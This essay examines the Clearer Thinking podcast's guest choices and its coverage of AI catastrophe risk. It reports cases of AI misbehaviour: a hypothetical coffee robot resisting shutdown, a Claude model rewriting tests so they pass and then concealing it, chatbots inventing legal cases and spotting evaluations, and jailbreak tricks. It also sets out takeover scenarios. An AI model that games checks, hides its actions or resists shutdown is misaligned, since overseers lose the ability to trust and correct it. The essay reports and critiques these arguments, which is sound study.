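The show sometimes directs listeners to another view on a disputed medical question. The notes for the 2026 episode on long COVID with the immunologist Carmen Scheibenbogen recommend an earlier conversation with Suzanne O'Sullivan about psychosomatic illness "to explore a different perspective". This does a little to address Kavanagh's worry about uncritical listeners, and Greenberg could easily do it more often.

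He has sometimes put political opponents in the same conversation. In November 2020 Cassandra Xia, a liberal who had left Google to work on climate change, talked for more than two hours with Hank Racette, a programmer and self-described classical liberal who worried about the decline of Western civilisation. They discussed tradition, free speech and climate change. Castle hoped listeners to such episodes would notice how much the two sides agree on, such as wanting their families to be healthy and safe, even when they disagree about how to achieve this.

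The blogger Tim Urban gave Greenberg another way to think about political disagreement by adding a vertical scale to the usual left-right one. People at the top are trying to work out what would be best for society, while those at the bottom only want to win, whatever the evidence. Greenberg found this clarifying and stressed that both the left and the right have people at each level. But his only example of the bottom was people shouting for a border wall. Including an example from the left would have made the idea more useful to listeners who suspected him of taking sides.

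### A partly shared community

Guests from effective altruism often discuss doubts about how to do good. Elie Hassenfeld, who runs GiveWell, discussed why it has so little confidence in some of the charities it recommends most highly, and why estimates of a charity's value usually fall as researchers learn more. The philosopher Michael Plant questioned why the movement measures health but gives little attention to how happy people say they are. In 2026 Marcus Davis, who runs the research organisation Rethink Priorities, talked about whether very different kinds of good can be compared.

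Dean Karlan's EA Global episode was about politics as well as evidence. He was chief economist at USAID, the US government's aid agency, from 2022 until he resigned in 2025. The conversation covered what happened to aid programmes when the government halted funding, which programmes private donors should rescue first, and why many voters think aid takes up a quarter of the federal budget when it is a tiny fraction.

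The live audience presumably cared about aid already, and so do many people who listen at home. Effective altruists and rationalists were prominent in the listener survey, though Greenberg gave no percentages. He has asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to nominate guests, so members of the movement have been able to influence the show.

A guest who shares a community with the audience can discuss the cost of saving a life without first defending the idea of putting a price on it. Listeners who reject that idea may want to hear the defence, but a host and guest who both take it for granted are less likely to give one. Disagreements such as Plant's help, though they are mostly about how to do effective altruism well.

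Greenberg also wants to reach people who have no interest in the movement. In 2024 he said he wanted more episodes on psychology that listeners could apply to their own lives. The autumn 2026 conversations with Itamar Shatz about procrastination and Katherine Saunders about why diets fail are good examples.

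## How the podcast covers AI risk

Clearer Thinking's home page lists artificial intelligence among the show's eleven topics. Some AI episodes cover everyday matters such as office work or phone scams. Others cover AI risk, especially superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms all humans at essentially every intellectual task. The guests fear such a system mainly because nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend.

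### Counting the episodes

The table below counts episodes whose title or description presents danger from advanced AI as a main subject. It excludes conversations about global catastrophes in general, even if AI came up.

| Period | Episodes | About AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2020 | 21 | 0 |
| 2021 | 64 | 2 |
| January to mid-April 2022 | 15 | 0 |
| July to October 2025 (episodes 271 to 284) | 14 | 4 |
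| January to mid-May 2026 | 16 | 0 |

The podcast seems to cover AI risk in bursts. The periods examined here include only 130 of about 330 episodes and leave out most of 2022 to 2025, so their average wouldn't reliably show how much of the whole podcast is about AI risk.

Two of the sixteen episodes in early 2026 were about AI. The journalist Evan Ratliff talked about AI "employees", voice cloning and scams, and Anton Korinek talked about jobs and the economy. Neither episode was about catastrophe. The podcast returned to AI risk on 23 May, ten days after that period ended, and Robert Wright discussed AI on the podcast in November.

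By March 2024, at least four episodes had been about AI risk, but Greenberg and Castle didn't discuss it when they looked back on 200 episodes that month.

### From a side interest to a subject

Several early guests worked on AI risk but discussed other subjects on the podcast. Anna Salamon had left graduate school to work on AI risk and was involved with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which spent many years looking for ways to make advanced AI safe. In October 2020, she and Greenberg discussed how to leave people a "line of retreat" and what to do when familiar ways of understanding the world stop working. Michael Vassar, who had led MIRI when it had an earlier name, talked about postmodernism and why people hide their real opinions.

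The first episode on AI risk itself came in March 2021, when the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy discussed whether anyone could control a superintelligence and why so few academics and companies were worried. Two months later Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, discussed why it is so hard to specify what people want from an AI. That September, more than a year before ChatGPT made language models famous, the show "interviewed" OpenAI's GPT-3 with help from the machine learning researcher Jeremy Nixon.

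The podcast released more episodes on AI risk after ChatGPT came out. Connor Leahy was a guest in June 2023, and Darren McKee, who had written a book explaining superintelligence to general readers, appeared later that year. Kat Woods, whose first episode in 2020 was about comforting people in distress, returned in 2024 to discuss AI safety. By then she had founded an organisation that supports AI safety projects.

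The four guests in the 2025 burst had different backgrounds. Gabriel Alfour founded the AI alignment company Conjecture with Leahy. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, leads the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Kristian Rönn wrote *The Darwinian Trap*, about how competition can reward behaviour that leaves everyone worse off, a problem that also applies to companies racing to build AI. Nate Soares is the president of MIRI.

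### A familiar argument

Leahy and Soares made much the same argument two years apart. Developers train a modern AI system on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then adjust it using example answers and people's ratings, rather than writing it line by line. Nobody fully understands the result, so it may pursue goals that nobody chose. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, an idea called instrumental convergence. A system much more capable than humans could take what it needed, and people would die as a side effect.

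The two men also used many of the same illustrations. Both pointed out that humans have been to the moon and chimpanzees haven't, compared people to ants on a building site, and said they couldn't predict the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves but could predict that he would win. Greenberg likes to get guests past their cached thoughts, but on AI risk a whole community shares many of those thoughts.

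### Would a harmful AI kill everyone?

In the 2023 episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, Leahy imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even with no will to live, the robot would stop its owner from switching it off, because it couldn't fetch coffee once it was off. Leahy added that companies were connecting AI to everything so quickly that there would be no off switch anyway.

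Greenberg was quick to question technical claims. When Leahy said that researchers have "no idea" how neural networks work, Greenberg suggested this was a bit of an exaggeration, and Leahy changed it to "basically no idea".

Leahy also described Conjecture's plan to build AI as smart as humans but no smarter. Greenberg asked what this could mean when computers already beat everyone at chess. Leahy dropped the phrase and said he meant AI that solves problems the way humans do, so that people can check each step. Greenberg then asked how this would make AI safe. Leahy admitted that it wouldn't solve alignment, since the system would still do harm if someone told it to.

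Near the end, Greenberg said sceptical listeners might accept that an AI told to make money could turn to blackmail or hacking, but not see how this would lead to everyone dying. He added that humans who want money don't usually destroy the world to get it, because other drives, such as protecting their children, hold them back.

Leahy answered the first point with the example of an AI that loves building obelisks. It digs up mountains for stone, people object, and it gets rid of them because they have nuclear weapons and are in the way. He answered the second by saying that most people try for a while and then settle for what they have, whereas developers build AI to get the highest score it can. Greenberg objected that even an Olympic athlete wouldn't destroy the world to win. Leahy asked whether the athlete would trample an ants' nest for a gold medal, and Greenberg said, "Of course."

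This explains well why a very powerful AI that cared nothing for people would be deadly, but it doesn't show that AI would be so indifferent. Leahy said that nobody knows how to give machines a dislike of killing. But he had already said that ChatGPT was usually helpful and polite until someone used a trick to get around its training. Training had evidently given it some restraint, though it is harder to know whether such restraint would last in a far more capable system.

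Greenberg supplied part of the argument about how an AI might become so powerful. He asked whether a thousand minds as good as the mathematician John von Neumann's could make a billion dollars, use it to create 100,000 more such minds, and then build a drone army. Each step seemed plausible to him, but a series of plausible steps can be unlikely as a whole. If each of five steps had an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance of completing all five would be only about 33%. Those odds would still be alarming, but Leahy sounded much surer.

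Leahy discussed the AI systems of June 2023, including AutoGPT, a program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop so that it could plan, search the web and act on what it found. He called it primitive but expected systems of this kind to end the world. He was right that they would improve quickly. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

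He also predicted that one of three things would happen within a couple of years: everyone would die, governments or something else would slow AI down, or developers would build systems that were safe only if used carefully. The first two haven't happened.

### Is better behaviour a reason for hope?

Greenberg recorded the episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) shortly before Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares said that building superhuman AI soon, with anything like current methods, "would be a death sentence".

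Greenberg's best challenge was that developers had become much better at controlling their models between GPT-3 and GPT-5. Soares replied that unusual cases reveal more about what an AI is really trying to do. Greenberg asked almost the same question again, which suggests he wasn't satisfied.

Soares answered more clearly this time, using an analogy to early humans. The smarter ones would have more children whether or not they cared about having as many descendants as possible, so an observer couldn't tell from this whether they cared. The difference would become obvious only when they invented birth control. Similarly, a chatbot will become more helpful in training whether it cares about the right things or about strange things that happen to produce the same behaviour.

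Soares therefore looked for cases where the two theories make different predictions. Some chatbots encourage users' delusions, even though they can explain why they shouldn't. Others invent legal cases after being told not to. He also recalled that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, changed the tests for a programming task to make them easier to pass. When users caught it, it apologised, did the same thing again and hid it better.

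Soares was right that evidence favours a theory only if that theory made the evidence more likely than its rival did. If both theories gave improved control a 90% chance, seeing it would favour neither. But the theories may give it different chances. If the hopeful theory gave it a 90% chance and the pessimistic one 60%, seeing it would multiply the odds in favour of the hopeful theory by 1.5.

Soares also counted strange behaviour as evidence for his theory, so he should count a decline in strange behaviour as evidence against it. His answer shows that better behaviour is weak evidence of safety, but he went too far in saying it wasn't evidence either way.

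Later in the conversation, Soares gave another reason for doubt, saying that AI models can already tell when someone is testing them and that some have taken this into account when reasoning about how to answer. A model's good behaviour is less reassuring if it suspects a test.

Greenberg also relayed an objection from someone he had asked for questions, who said that climate scientists have data and models, while people who worry about AI have only vague theories. Soares compared the problem to choosing a dictator by letting a candidate run a village for a week. A good week wouldn't show what the candidate would do with an army. He conceded that he had no meaningful statistics.

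The comparison is a good reason to distrust a reassuring test, but it isn't evidence that the candidate is a tyrant. Soares made a stronger case for caution than for the certainty in his book's title, and Greenberg didn't ask him to explain the difference.

### Could governments stop it?

Soares wanted a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, enforced by diplomacy, or by sabotage if diplomacy failed. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, gave more detail in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026).

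His plan would begin with the United States and China. They would ban anyone from training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and monitor training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to register any connected group of chips at least as powerful as 16 Nvidia H100s. People could keep using existing AI models.

Bourgon thought this was feasible because so few companies make the necessary hardware. Three design the chips, one in Taiwan manufactures 90% of them, and one in the Netherlands makes the machines that produce them.

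Greenberg first asked about the benefits people would miss out on, such as a superintelligent doctor in every pocket or a tutor for every child. Bourgon said he wanted those things too, but nobody would enjoy them if everyone were dead. He added that developers could continue with specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

The strength of this argument depends on the size of the risk. Bourgon put the chance that things go very badly at about 25% to 75%, depending on the day, and pointed out that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. Someone who put the risk at 1% might be more reluctant to delay cures for diseases. Bourgon was noticeably less certain than Soares, who works for the same organisation.

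Greenberg then asked how easily a country could cheat. Bourgon suggested inspectors, including surprise checks modelled on nuclear treaties, and chips that could show what people were using them for. Much of the technology exists, he said, but engineers still need to make it hard to tamper with.

This answer is reasonable for large data centres but weaker for better algorithms, which let developers build equally capable AI with less computing power. Bourgon admitted that the agreement could only gain time, perhaps 10 or 20 years, and even that may be optimistic. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, after two years a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what had previously taken 36 times as many. The agreement would also restrict some research, which could slow this progress,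 but research is harder to monitor than a large data centre.

The hardest question was how any of this could happen while Donald Trump was president. Bourgon thought Trump probably hadn't engaged with the arguments, and admitted he didn't know how to get world leaders to agree about the danger. He took hope from Ronald Reagan, who was depressed for two weeks after watching *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and later negotiated with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

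Bourgon also suggested starting with a smaller agreement, such as one not to publicly release AI models with dangerous hacking abilities. That seems sensible, but he admitted he doubted there were 10 or 20 years to build up to a full agreement, and he offered no solution to this problem.

Greenberg thought Trump might well act if he believed the danger was real and expected to get credit for dealing with it. Bourgon agreed, saying Trump likes to make deals and can change his position.

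### Who gets to disagree

Ten guests came on to discuss AI risk: Yampolskiy, Miles, Leahy, McKee, Woods, Alfour, Aguirre, Rönn, Soares and Bourgon. All ten think the danger is serious, and none came to argue that AI should develop faster. None was then working for a company building the most advanced models. Leahy had the closest experience, having led EleutherAI, an online group devoted to large language models. Two guests lead MIRI and two founded Conjecture.

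These ten aren't all the guests who have discussed AI on the show, and people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to want to talk about it. But an episode about the danger could just as easily feature someone who doubts it.

Greenberg raises doubts himself, often very well, but he can't always follow them up as a committed sceptic would. In Bourgon's episode, he mentioned the theory that AI companies exaggerate the danger to impress investors. Bourgon found it unconvincing because the companies could attract investors by talking about the benefits, and most of their leaders had been worried before they ran AI companies. Greenberg added that scaring regulators would be a strange way to build a business. Both points are reasonable, but a sceptic might have replied that large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

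Bourgon also described what the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said about the risks. It would have been useful to hear a researcher from one of those companies answer Soares on whether better behaviour is a good sign.

### What Greenberg thinks

In these three conversations, Greenberg didn't say how likely he thought a catastrophe was. Many of his questions begin with what "some people" believe, so they are poor evidence of his own opinions.

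He did state a few views directly. In 2023 he said it seemed only a matter of time before something like AutoGPT did "something awful". In 2025 he told Soares that it was very hard to be sure superintelligence wasn't 10 or 20 years away. He also said current AI had surprised him, because ten years earlier he wouldn't have thought a system could be so general and still fail at things a 14-year-old can do.

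Greenberg raised his most distinctive worry in his conversation with Bourgon. He said that even if people learned to control superintelligence, he still wouldn't feel very good about it, because it would give so much power to whoever was in charge. Solving alignment wouldn't remove this danger, and might make it worse by giving that person a more obedient system. Bourgon agreed that it was a serious problem and asked whether anyone should trust companies, governments or individuals with so much power. Greenberg then moved on to what needed to happen, and most of the remaining conversation was about preventing superintelligence, with little about who should control it.
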